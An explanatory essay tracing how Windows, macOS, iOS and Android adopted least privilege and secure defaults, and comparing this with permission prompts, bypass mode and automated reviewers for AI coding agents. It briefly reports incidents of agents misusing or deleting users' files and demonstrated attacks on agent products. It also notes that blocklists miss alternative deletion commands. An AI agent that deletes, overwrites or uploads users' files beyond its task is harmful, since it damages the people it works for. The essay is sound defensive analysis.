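# How operating systems moved to least privilege by default, and what that teaches about AI agent tools

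## Least privilege, defaults and the ways software is restricted

An operating system controls what each program on a computer may read, change or connect to. For decades, a program on a personal computer could do nearly anything its user could do. Windows, iOS, Android and macOS each moved towards *least privilege*, the principle that a program or user should have only the access its task needs. They also made many of the restrictions *secure defaults*, protective settings that apply unless someone changes them. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, have brought back something like the old arrangement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission checks switched off.

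Windows users and many users of AI agents accepted a known danger because the safer setting got in the way of their work. Before Windows Vista, Microsoft was already arguing for restricting programs because malicious software relies on its victim's own rights to steal data or log keystrokes, as Merrifield wrote in *Using a Least-Privileged User Account*. Almost all Windows users then worked from administrator accounts, because Windows created accounts that way and many programs failed with fewer rights. Many agent users remove restrictions, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have to answer in a session.

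### Three principles from 1975

The vocabulary for this trade-off dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, three of which matter most here.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, an airline might let its booking clerks make and cancel reservations for passengers who give their names, but let only the gate staff print a flight's passenger list. A careless or dishonest booking clerk could not reveal who is on board. The principle limits the damage from an accident and makes the cause quicker to find, since fewer programs could be responsible.

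A system with fail-safe defaults denies access unless a rule allows it, rather than allowing access unless a rule forbids it. This makes omissions easier to notice, because a legitimate user missing from a list of permissions will complain the same day, whereas a dangerous case missing from a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed for years. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives a shop's emergency exit as an everyday example, since nobody can enter through it from the street and people inside may use it only in an emergency.

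Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine, and must match their own idea of what they want to protect. People who have to translate that idea into very different rules will make errors. The file chooser on a Mac meets the standard well. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains that the operating system displays the chooser outside the app and gives the app access to whatever file the user picks. The user thinks only about which photo to open, and the same click grants the permission.

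These principles conflict. Strict least privilege requires a separate decision about each file, device and network address. Somebody has to make those decisions, whether the developer beforehand, the platform's owner, or the user in the middle of other work.

### A photo folder and a driver

A photo editor might need to read the user's photo folder and install a driver for a new camera. A driver is the software an operating system uses to control a device. Reading the folder involves only the user's own files, but installing the driver can affect the whole machine, because drivers typically run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where privilege is greatest.

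| Arrangement | Read the photo folder | Install the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account with full rights | Yes, without asking | Yes, without asking |
| Standard account | Yes, without asking | Only after elevation |
| Sandbox with no exceptions (macOS) | No | No |
| Sandbox with declared permissions (macOS) | Yes, as far as the declaration goes | No |
| Runtime privacy prompt | If the user agrees | No effect; elevation still applies |

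On Windows XP, where administrator accounts were the norm, the editor could do both jobs without the user seeing anything, and so could an intruder. Heaton warned in *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to Windows Vista* that malware exploiting a program in such an account can open firewall ports, create more administrator accounts and install a rootkit to hide itself.

A standard account stops the editor from installing the driver but lets it read the user's photos, because programs inherit the rights of the user who starts them. To install the driver, the editor needs *elevation*, the step by which a program running with ordinary rights obtains administrator rights. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* lists a digital camera driver among the things that require it. A standard user must supply an administrator's credentials. Under User Account Control (UAC), the Windows feature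 that manages elevation, administrators also start their programs with ordinary rights, but they can elevate by clicking Yes. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, an approved program receives the full administrator access token, the record of what an account may do. A user who meant to allow only the driver installation therefore also lets the program do everything else an administrator can.

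In a *sandbox*, the operating system limits the files, network and devices that a program can reach, whichever account runs it. On a Mac, each sandboxed app has unrestricted use of a private folder, its container, but not of the user's home folder. A sandboxed app also can't load the driver. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists loading kernel extensions, which add code to the kernel, among the activities that the system forbids to sandboxed apps.

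A photo editor needs to open photos, so Apple lets developers declare exceptions to the sandbox. Each one is an *entitlement*, a capability in the app's code signature that the system checks before granting access. One entitlement covers only the files that the user picks in the file chooser, while another covers the whole Pictures folder, so the user doesn't have to decide about each photo. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) discusses a similar case and notes that every exception weakens the sandbox, and that some apps have so many that they seem allowed to do almost anything. Users have no practical way to remove an entitlement, because doing so means stripping the signature, and the altered app will almost certainly not run. Developers cannot give their apps access to the full disk, which a backup program needs. Only the user can grant it, in the system settings.

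A *permission prompt* asks the user to approve or refuse an access or action before it happens. Prompts are often combined with declarations. A Mac developer whose app needs the user's contacts or location first enables that option and writes a reason for it, as *Playing in the Mac App Sandbox* describes, and the system asks the user when the app needs access. macOS also guards certain folders against apps that have no sandbox, so the photo editor would still face this check outside the App Store if the photos were in one of those folders. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) set out plans for Windows to ask for similar consent, as mobile phones do, before apps access files, cameras and microphones.

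### Whose mistakes, and whose files

An office that gives its staff standard accounts is partly protecting its computers from its staff. Heaton mentions users who change sensitive settings or install unapproved software. These accounts also protect the system from programs, because malware that arrives through a browser cannot easily embed itself in Windows without administrator rights. But they do very little to protect the user's own files from programs. A photo editor running under a standard account could send every photo to a stranger or delete the whole folder without administrator rights.

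Saltzer and Schroeder wrote mainly about computers shared by many people, where the obvious threat to a file was another user. They also recognized the threat from programs, and their glossary defines *confinement* as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. On a computer with one owner, separating user accounts protects little of what the owner would miss most, so sandboxes and privacy prompts have to protect it.

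### How an agent runs a command

An *agent* is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other tools. The model only generates text, so a second program, the *harness*, runs the agent's tool calls and applies its permission settings. In the cycle that Zhong and colleagues describe, the user starts a session in a project folder and types a task, which the harness passes to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness checks the request, may ask the user about it, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next call. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

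According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code checks a command against deny rules first, then the session's permission mode, then *allow rules*, which are saved instructions to let matching commands run without asking. It asks the user only about commands that these steps haven't already settled. An approved command then runs on the user's machine with the user's rights.

An agent given the photo editor's two jobs, in an ordinary account with no sandbox, has the same access as the editor. It can read the photo folder but cannot install the driver without elevation. Its needs are much harder to declare in advance, though, because a developer knows that a photo editor will open photos, whereas the files an agent needs depend on what the user asks for next. Its approval prompts are also harder to judge, because they show a command while the user cares about the effect. Zhong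 and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although approving it authorises any code in the script. The user has to translate the command into its effect, which is the kind of translation Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Lists of forbidden commands have the problem that fail-safe defaults are meant to avoid. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`.

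*Bypass mode*, popularly called "yolo mode", is a setting in which an agent acts without permission prompts. In some products it also removes the sandbox. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the Claude Code version, which runs tool calls immediately, with a few exceptions. Deny rules still apply, and by default the harness still stops a command that it recognises as deleting the home folder or the root of the disk. Anthropic tells users to use the mode only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with root (full administrator) rights unless it is in a recognised sandbox. This restriction helps protect the system, but on a personal laptop an agent in bypass mode can still read, overwrite or upload the user's photos without asking.

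Users who tire of approval prompts could use a sandbox instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic's alternative is an *automated reviewer*, a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. It has been the default for most of the company's subscribers since August 2026.

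### What the evidence can show

Telemetry, the usage data that companies collect from their own products, covers real work at a scale outsiders cannot match, but it does not record why people did what they did. By Anthropic's count, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This may be because they are inattentive or because most of the commands are harmless, and Anthropic suspects some of each. Similarly, 25% of sessions start in bypass mode, but that figure does not separate disposable containers, where Anthropic recommends the mode, from laptops that hold personal files. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and Anthropic published these when it announced a new default.

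An experiment can test whether people approve prompts because they aren't paying attention or because the commands are harmless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, so that approval was always an error. Only 143 testers caught it. However, they were not working on their own projects and knew that someone was evaluating them, so people guarding their own files might do better or worse. Surveys can reveal motives that logs don't record, such as why someone turned prompts off, but they depend on people remembering their habits and reporting them honestly.

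Entitlements are stored in an app's signature, so researchers can count them without the developer's help. Apple has required sandboxing in the Mac App Store since June 2012 (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, *State of the Sandbox*, 2019), so a high share of sandboxed apps there is evidence of enforcement more than of developers' enthusiasm. The entitlements are more informative about how much each sandbox still restricts its app, although an app may never use a capability it declares.

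Incident reports show that a failure can happen, and often how, but they can't show how frequently it happens because sessions that go well aren't reported. Collections of reports also mix actual harm with demonstrated attacks and potential flaws. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 205 of them from issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, and found confirmed harm in 158. The rest were demonstrated attacks or flaws with no demonstrated impact. Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on a shipped product. Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 file reports, more than any other harness, but this could be due to its popularity as easily as to its faults.

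Some questions, such as what happens when one company controls which programs people can install, require comparing whole platforms. But platforms differ in many ways at once. iOS began on a new phone with no older programs to break, while Windows and macOS each had years of software to keep running. If iPhone apps turned out to be better confined, the cause could be Apple's rules, its control of the store or the absence of older software.

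## Windows: what Microsoft's records show

Microsoft had to restrict programs that people already used every day, and many of those programs had never run without full rights. Windows NT, the business line from which Windows XP descends, had accounts without administrator rights from its first version. Windows 95, 98 and Me, which most homes used, had no such accounts, as Johansson explains in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*. XP put home and business users on the same system in 2001, and home users kept using their older programs on it.

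Few people used XP's standard accounts. Johansson puts the share of Windows users with administrator rights at over 90%. He mentions that a traveller with a standard account could not even change the computer's time zone. Ben Fathi, who ran core operating-system development at Microsoft, gives two reasons for the habit in *User Account Control* (October 2008). People expected to control their own machines, and Windows made the first account an administrator because every computer needs at least one. Developers could assume that their customers were administrators, so they wrote programs that failed for anyone who wasn't. People who tried a standard account soon ran into one of these programs, which gave them a reason to go back to an administrator account.

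### Programs that did not need the rights they required

Microsoft once published a list of 188 programs that would not work properly without administrator rights. In *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities*, Chen, Dunagan and colleagues looked for the reasons in eight cases. They modified the core of Windows XP so that whenever an administrator's program passed a security check, the system repeated the check as if the user were not an administrator, and logged any that then failed. They logged only these checks because programs fail many others with no visible effect. When they started a Bob the Builder children's game, the tracer intercepted 4,002 checks, of which 899 would have failed without administrator rights, but the system logged only 15. The researchers could then run a program from an ordinary account, force the logged checks to succeed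 and see whether it worked.

| Program | What required administrator rights | Was there a case for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob the Builder | Kept its settings in a part of the registry shared by all users | No |
| Razzle, a Microsoft tool for developers | A helper program removed ordinary users' access to the source code | No |
| Microsoft Greetings 2001 | Kept its settings in a shared location | No |
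| Remote Access Service | Listed every user's network connections | Yes |
| Windows power options | One user's choices affect everyone on the computer | Yes |
| Windows clock and calendar | Opened only in a form that could change the time | No |
| Diablo II | Apparently asked for more access to the CD drive than it needed | No |
| TurboTax 2003 | Checked that the user was an administrator | No |

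Most of the faults were easy to fix. The next version of Greetings did not have the problem. TurboTax worked once the researchers bypassed its check, and they completed a tax form and printed it to a file. They suspected that its maker had added the check as a quick answer to privacy complaints, since an administrator could read everybody's data anyway. Diablo II displayed a message that the CD drive was empty, which would have led most people to look for the wrong fault. Chen and colleagues argue that messages like this pushed people to run everything as administrators, because finding the true cause took too long and there were too many such programs to start each one from a separate account.

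The study shows that programs often required full rights because of an oversight, which their developers could fix with little work if they had a reason to. It can't show how common each cause was, since it covered eight programs chosen because they failed.

Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, were a more urgent problem for Microsoft. Code Red and Nimda spread in 2001 and Blaster in 2003. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and in 2004 Service Pack 2 for Windows XP turned the firewall on by default. In *Update on UAC*, DeVaan credits that service pack with pioneering the company's "secure by default" principle. The service pack did not change administrator accounts, but a standard account would not have stopped Blaster, because it attacked a service built into Windows. Administrator rights mattered more for the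 other threats that Chen and colleagues list, such as spyware, malicious email and attacks on web browsers, because these took over a program the user was running and gained its rights.

### From sign-in to elevation

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, made its first account a new type of administrator account called Protected Admin. According to Fathi, Windows creates two tokens when such a user signs in, one the same as a standard user's and one with full administrator rights. It uses the standard one for everyday work. When an operation needs more rights, Windows switches the screen to the *secure desktop*, a separate display that other programs cannot imitate, to show the elevation prompt. Without the secure desktop, malware could draw a fake prompt to trick the user into clicking Yes.

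Many users asked why Windows needed permission for something they had just double-clicked. Hiskey, then UAC's lead program manager, answered them in *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* in mid-2006, while Vista was still in testing. Windows lets programs send keystrokes on the user's behalf so that people can dictate an email, for example. Malware can use the same feature to start an administrative program, and Windows cannot tell its keystrokes from a real user's.

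Testers also asked to exempt trusted parts of Windows from the prompts. Hiskey refused because malware could start an exempted tool with its own instructions. For example, if a user had exempted the Microsoft Management Console to get at the device settings, malware could use it to create an administrator account. An agent's allow rules carry the same risk when a permitted command can do something harmful with different arguments.

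Hiskey admitted that the test versions produced far too many prompts, and described three ways to reduce them. One was to change Windows so that standard users could do more without elevation. For example, they could install all critical updates at once, but still needed elevation to choose among updates or remove one. Malware could therefore use the new feature only to install every critical update, which would make the computer safer.

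Microsoft used *shims* for programs it could not rewrite. These are sets of rules and code that Windows applies to a particular program to keep it working. If a program starts only on Windows XP, a shim can report that it is running on XP. Another kind redirects files. *Meet UAC* (2007) describes how 32-bit Vista silently redirected a program's files when it tried to write to protected places, such as the Program Files folder. UAC's developers explained in the comments under Hiskey's post that the data went into a private store for that user. The program behaved as if it had saved its settings in the shared folder, and no other user was affected. One tester reported that redirection worked for the chat program mIRC but failed with a similar one, HydraIRC, which seemed to keep reading the original files.

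Microsoft's third measure was to help software makers fix their own programs by offering written guidance, a diagnostic tool and a travelling laboratory. Shims gave some developers less reason to make these fixes, because a program that worked under a shim produced fewer complaints.

### "To annoy users"

In April 2008 David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had helped to develop UAC, told the RSA security conference that "the reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users," and added that he was serious, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). Microsoft wanted people to stop working as administrators and software companies to stop writing programs that required it, and Cross called UAC the "heavy hammer" needed for this change.

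Microsoft meant to put pressure on developers through their customers. On XP, a program that wrote to a protected part of the registry had caused its developer no trouble. On Vista, it could interrupt customers with a prompt every time it started, and they could complain, refuse the prompt or switch to a competitor. The developer could stop the prompts with the kind of small fix that Chen and colleagues had found in most of their cases.

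Cross's account came more than a year after Vista's release and may overstate how deliberate the annoyance was. In 2006 Hiskey treated the number of prompts as a defect and called reducing it the team's main job, warning that annoyed users might turn UAC off and be less safe. Johansson, who wrote about security for Microsoft's *TechNet Magazine*, denied that Microsoft had set out to annoy anyone, but agreed that UAC put pressure on developers. In Johansson's account, its main purpose was to get more people working with ordinary rights, which would force developers to write software that ran with those rights. Prompts would then become rarer, and people might start to read them.

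### Fewer programs asking

Fathi's October 2008 post has the best published evidence on whether this worked. In Vista's first several months, 775,312 different programs produced elevation prompts, counting a program and its installer separately. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks producing prompts had fallen 78%, to 168,149. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. A session is the time from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours.

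These figures came from volunteers who agreed to send Microsoft data about their use of Windows. Everyone with Vista had UAC, so there was no comparison group without it, and the fall could have several causes. Fathi points out that people install programs and change settings mostly when a computer is new, so sessions with prompts would have become rarer even if developers had changed nothing. Vista's first buyers may also have experimented more than later buyers. Microsoft's shims could stop a program's prompts without any change by its developer. And a count of different programs rises with the number of computers and the length of time observed, so the 78% is a fair measure only if those stayed roughly the same.

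Still, developers probably caused much of the decline by changing their programs. New customers were buying Vista and setting up their computers throughout the period, so the settling-in effect should have reduced the number of programs causing prompts less than the share of sessions with prompts. Microsoft's own components also accounted for 29 of the 50 most frequent prompts after Vista's first service pack, up from 17 in the original release, even though the service pack removed some of Windows' own prompts. Fathi attributes this to other companies reducing their prompts faster. A fall in installations would have had a similar effect, so this is only supporting evidence. Windows itself still caused about 40% of all prompts, so Microsoft was responsible for much of the annoyance while it was trying to put pressure on other developers.

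People changed less than programs did. In the first half of 2008, 75% of non-server machines had a single account with full administrator rights. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. These approval rates are ambiguous, like the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, because most people who see a prompt have just asked for something that requires it. Fathi worried that they were clicking out of habit. In one Microsoft laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember having seen one. With redesigned prompts, 83% could explain them. Neither figure measures whether people refused a dangerous request, which Motiee and colleagues later tested in the laboratory.

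### Who left it on

In early 2008 the editor of the magazine *Maximum PC* wrote that most users turned UAC off almost immediately. A Microsoft employee checked this against 9 million sessions from October to December 2007, excluding the company's own computers. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%, according to Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008). Cross gave the same number at the RSA conference, but CRN reported it as a share of users. The share of users could have been higher or lower, because people who log on more often account for more sessions.

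The figure refutes the magazine's claim but doesn't show that people liked UAC. Fathi conceded that the setting to turn it off was hard to find, and some of those who left it on may never have looked for it. Some of the sessions without UAC may not reflect a user's choice, because according to Johansson some large retailers sold computers with it already off. Even if users had chosen to turn it off in all of those sessions, 12% is about half the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. Vista's consumers were a much broader group than people who use a coding agent, and they saw far fewer prompts, with none at all in two-thirds of their sessions.

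### A quieter default, and an argument about it

Vista users could either see every prompt or turn them all off. Windows 7 had four settings, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes. The strictest kept Vista's behaviour. The new default showed a prompt when programs tried to change the system, but not when users changed Windows' own settings. The third setting differed from the default only in showing the prompt on the normal desktop, where other software might interfere with it. The fourth turned UAC off.

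Before the public beta, Microsoft tested the new default on ordinary people, giving half of them the new setting and half Vista's, DeVaan reported in February 2009. People became irritated if they saw more than two prompts in a session. They saw that many in about 1 session in 7 with Vista's setting and 1 in 24 with the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the groups in how many people had malware that its Defender program removed.

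This was better evidence than the Vista telemetry because both groups used the same version of Windows at the same time. It supports the finding about irritation well, but the malware result is weaker. Defender counted only malware it could detect, and DeVaan gives neither the size of the groups nor the number of infections, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. It is also possible that the extra prompts had been doing little to stop malware.

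To reduce prompts in Windows 7, Microsoft let some of its own components elevate silently, although Hiskey had rejected this three years earlier. Critics of the beta soon found that a script could turn UAC off without a prompt by sending keystrokes to the control panel, because changing the UAC level counted as changing a Windows setting. DeVaan replied that this was not a vulnerability, because the malicious program would already have to be running on the computer, and nobody had reported a way for one to get onto it without the user's consent.

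Most commenters on DeVaan's post accepted the quieter default but wanted one more prompt, for changes to UAC itself, which almost nobody would see. One wrote that a child's friend could take a drink from the fridge without telling anyone, but could not remove the lock from the bedroom door. Another defended Microsoft's reasoning, arguing that most installers already request administrator rights, so a malicious one that the user approves has no need to disable UAC. Within days Microsoft agreed to add the prompt, and the released version of Windows 7 prompts the user before the UAC level changes.

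The argument reflected a disagreement about what UAC was. DeVaan wrote that it was not a *security boundary*, meaning a separation whose failure the maker treats as a vulnerability and undertakes to fix. Johansson had given the technical reason. Ordinary and elevated programs shared a desktop, and Microsoft had never intended to isolate them from each other completely. If a user ran malware and then elevated another program, the malware might be able to take control of that program. Over the years, attackers found ways around the prompt, and Microsoft did not treat these as breaches of a boundary.

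UAC could be useful without being a security boundary. It mainly affected ordinary software, because developers whose customers complained about prompts had a reason to stop their programs from triggering them, even if a skilled attacker could avoid them. Many of the users clicking Yes, however, probably thought the prompt was a barrier. Johansson blamed Microsoft for some of this confusion because its Vista security guide presented UAC as the main defence against malware.

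### Sandboxed apps that few developers wanted

UAC did not stop a program with ordinary rights from reading the user's files. Windows 8 addressed this in 2012 with a new kind of app that ran in a sandbox and came through Microsoft's store. Desktop programs still worked outside the sandbox, and developers mostly kept writing them. To write a sandboxed app, developers had to learn new programming interfaces and accept limits on what the app could do, while customers could still download the unrestricted desktop version from a website. Removing an unnecessary demand for administrator rights had taken much less work, and it got rid of a prompt that customers hated.

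Microsoft's later changes to the Store suggest how weak the uptake was. The Store began accepting repackaged desktop programs in 2016 and unpackaged ones in 2021, and neither kind had to run in the sandbox. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) adds in-app purchases for some packaged apps that require elevation. A Windows program may therefore come from the Store without being confined.

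### Administrator protection

Microsoft is now trying to replace the design it introduced in 2007 with Administrator protection, which its *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains to developers. Under UAC, an administrator's two tokens belong to the same account, so ordinary and elevated programs share files and registry settings, and an ordinary program can leave something there that affects an elevated one. Administrator protection uses a hidden second account instead. When the user approves an elevation, ideally with a face, fingerprint or PIN, Windows creates an administrator token from the hidden account, gives it to the program that asked, and destroys it when the program ends. Administrator protection also removes the silent elevations that Microsoft added for Windows 7, so users may see more prompts.

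The separation breaks some things that worked before. If a program runs elevated and saves a document, the file goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder, where the user may not think to look. A dark theme chosen in Notepad does not carry over to an elevated Notepad. Microsoft does not support running Visual Studio, its own programming tool, elevated with the feature on. It gives developers much the same advice as in 2006, which is to ask for elevation only for the specific task that needs it, and preferably not at all.

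In May 2025 Microsoft wrote that it aimed to enable Administrator protection by default "very soon", and called it a new security boundary. In January 2026 it added a note to that post saying it had found a reliability problem and had disabled the feature in both the released and test versions of Windows. On 6 March 2026 Microsoft brought the feature back for testers, off by default (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)*, 2026).

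Administrator protection began to reach the released version of Windows 11 on 27 August 2026, still off by default. In the notes for that update, Microsoft describes it as a way to make attacks harder and says it is "not classified as a formal security boundary", so the company had withdrawn its stronger claim of the year before. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) lists the Home edition as supported, but the switch in the Windows Security settings is only a preview, and the other ways to enable the feature are management tools that few home users have. People with one administrator account and nobody to manage the computer, whom Vista's default reached, are therefore the least likely to get it.

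### The plans of February 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft announced consent prompts, called User Transparency and Consent, that would extend restrictions from the system to the user's own data. Windows would also ask before an app installed other software the user had not intended, and users could change their answers later. A companion plan, Baseline Security Mode, would allow only properly signed apps, services and drivers to run by default, though users and administrators could grant exceptions. Microsoft promised to introduce both in phases, first letting users and administrators see what apps do, and said that existing well-behaved apps would continue to work.

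The first concrete result came on 17 November 2026, when Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) announced a preview of baseline protection for testers, with general release planned for 2027. The feature checks eight conditions when the computer starts, including that malicious software cannot load during startup and that Windows accepts only signed and certified drivers. It then gives a single yes-or-no answer that users, administrators and apps can check. If the answer is no, the owner of a personal computer can turn on the missing protections with one button.

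All eight protections already existed in Windows, and they concern hardware, drivers and the system's core. None of them enforces the signing requirement for ordinary apps, the part of the February plan that would affect most developers. The August update added a form of isolation for coding agents, but baseline protection does not include the consent prompts for ordinary programs, and Microsoft gave no date for them in February. In late 2026, a photo editor downloaded from a website can by default still read a Windows user's whole photo folder without a consent prompt.

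## iPhone and Android: platform rules and measurements of apps

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale that October. Apple and Google could isolate every app from the start because there were almost no older third-party programs to break. Developers wrote apps to work within those limits because their customers had no unrestricted versions to compare them with.

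### A separate account for every app

Google built Android on Linux, which gives each person sharing a computer a user ID to keep them out of each other's files. Android assigns these IDs to apps instead. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that each app has its own ID and runs in its own process, and that the kernel enforces the separation regardless of the programming language the developer used. A photo editor therefore cannot open a banking app's private files.

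This isolation had gaps. Developers could make an app's files readable by every other app, which led to leaks. Android 9 blocked this in 2018, but only for apps whose developers had declared them ready for that version. Photos and downloads were also stored outside the private folders, in shared storage that any app with the storage permission could read.

Every third-party iPhone app runs in a sandbox with its own home directory and can reach other information only through services that iOS provides, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. iOS also runs only code signed with an Apple-issued certificate. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* says that the company verifies each developer's identity before issuing a certificate. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* says that outside the European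 Union, apps must come from the App Store and pass both automated and human review.

These rules made Apple a *platform gatekeeper*, a party that can refuse to distribute or run software that breaks its rules. Google had less control because Android users could install apps from outside Google's store, which at first published apps without reviewing them.

The sandbox did not determine what apps could do with information that many of them had a reason to use, such as the user's contacts. Until iOS 6 in 2012, an iPhone app could copy those contacts without asking permission.

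### A list to accept at installation

Android users approved an app's permissions only once, when they installed it. The developer listed the permissions, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Google labelled some "normal", such as changing the wallpaper, and others "dangerous", such as sending text messages or reading contacts. It reserved a third group mostly for apps that came with the phone.

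*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) measured how many apps asked for permissions they never used. Google's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 operations. The researchers modified Android to log permission checks, ran automated tests and found 1,259 operations that required a permission. They then built a tool, Stowaway, to compare the operations in an app's code with the permissions the app requested.

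Researchers ran Stowaway, a tool that detects apps requesting permissions they don't need, on 940 Android apps from October 2010, most of them among the most popular free ones. It flagged 18 of the 40 apps that the researchers also checked by hand, and they confirmed 17 of those. It flagged 36% of the other 900, but it could not follow all the code in some of them. For the 795 apps it could follow, the researchers estimated that 30% were overprivileged, after allowing for false alarms. More than half of the overprivileged apps in that group had just one unneeded permission.

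Many of the causes were mistakes, as on Windows XP. Of the apps that requested the camera permission needlessly, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Other developers requested pairs of permissions with similar names, or copied wrong advice from message boards. Developers also had a reason to request permissions they might want later, because Android would not automatically install an update that added permissions.

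Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege. The small number of surplus permissions per app supports this conclusion, but they counted a permission as unnecessary only if the app's code didn't use it. A torch app that read the user's location to sell advertising would have passed. The study also didn't compare these apps with apps under another system, so it can't show whether listing permissions at installation restrained anyone.

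### A question during use, for apps that were ready

Starting with Android 6.0, released in late 2015, users could install an app without granting any dangerous permission. The app had to ask when it needed one, and users could refuse and still use the rest of the app. Felt's 2012 study of user attention had found that few people looked at the list of permissions shown at installation, and Wijesekera's field study found that apps often used their permissions while not visible on screen.

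The new default did not apply to every app on a new phone. Each Android app declares a *target version*, the newest version of Android its developer has prepared it for. To keep older apps working, Android applies many new restrictions only to apps that target the version that introduced them or a later one. A developer who left the target at Android 5.1 therefore kept the old list, even on a phone running Android 6.0.

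| Version the app targets | On a phone with Android 5.1 | On a phone with Android 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Android 5.1 | User accepts the whole list at installation | User accepts the whole list at installation |
| Android 6.0 | User accepts the whole list at installation | App asks for each group of permissions during use |

Developers who delayed upgrading lost access to new system features but could still fix bugs and add features of their own. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) attributes Google's decision to let developers wait to the variety of Android hardware. It contrasts this with Apple, which required every app to follow its 2012 privacy change to run on the newest iOS.

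Their study followed 13,599 popular apps from April 2016 to March 2018. They installed the apps on simulated phones, updated them every month, and recorded each app's target version and permissions. To judge which permissions an app needed, they grouped apps with similar purposes and counted a permission as essential if more than 75% of the group requested it. By this test, location is essential for a navigation app but the phone log is not.

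Mayya and Viswanathan found that apps requesting more non-essential permissions were slower to move to Android 6.0, while essential permissions made no difference. The developers of these apps might have been slow to make any upgrade, so the researchers also checked the earlier move to Android 5, which did not restrict permissions, and found no similar delay. Viswanathan told Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, that the two had expected the delays to have operational causes.

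They also matched 2,628 apps that moved to Android 6.0 with 2,628 similar apps that had not. After the move, apps requested 6% fewer non-essential permissions than their matches, and about as many essential ones. This comparison comes closer than the 2011 study to isolating the effect of the new default, because it removes trends common to all apps. But developers chose when to move. A developer who was already rewriting an app may have removed unneeded permissions at the same time, and matching apps on features such as ratings and file size would not show this.

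Apps that moved also gained little in ratings, about 0.004 of a star on an average of 4.04. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2025), the published version of the study, adds data on downloads and reports that apps that delayed had a significant loss of both downloads and ratings. Even so, apps that carried advertising and asked for more permissions than they needed tended to wait, presumably because the data was worth more to their developers than the lost customers.

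### The end of the delay

Google used its store to close the loophole. *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come* (Cunningham, 2017) announced in December 2017 that new apps on Google Play would have to target at least Android 8.0 from August 2018, and updates to existing apps from November 2018. The minimum would then rise every year. By 31 August 2025, it had reached Android 15 for most new apps and updates.

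An app that receives no updates is exempt, so a photo editor whose developer abandoned it in 2017 could stay in the store with its old list. Most developers cannot use this exemption for long, because they want to fix bugs and keep their customers.

*Expanding target API level requirements* (Cunningham, 2019) reports that more than 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018. The count has no comparison group, and some of those apps would have added support anyway. Still, the target API level requirement reached developers who had not made the change during the two years when it was voluntary, including those with a commercial reason to wait.

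Cunningham reports that over 95% of the spyware Google detected outside Play, where the rule did not apply, deliberately targeted Android 5.1 or earlier to avoid runtime permissions. Because these programs were malicious, the figure is weak evidence about ordinary developers, but it shows that attackers knew about the loophole and considered the prompts worth avoiding. Google responded by warning users when they installed a new app, from any source, that had an old target. Major Chinese app stores, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, planned to adopt a minimum target in 2019.

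### Telling developers what their competitors do

In August 2017 Google began warning developers in its store when their app requested a permission that hardly any similar apps used. The warning appeared in the report from Google's automated tests, which developers could choose to run, and they could ignore it. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*, by Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues at Google (2019), describes the system and its results.

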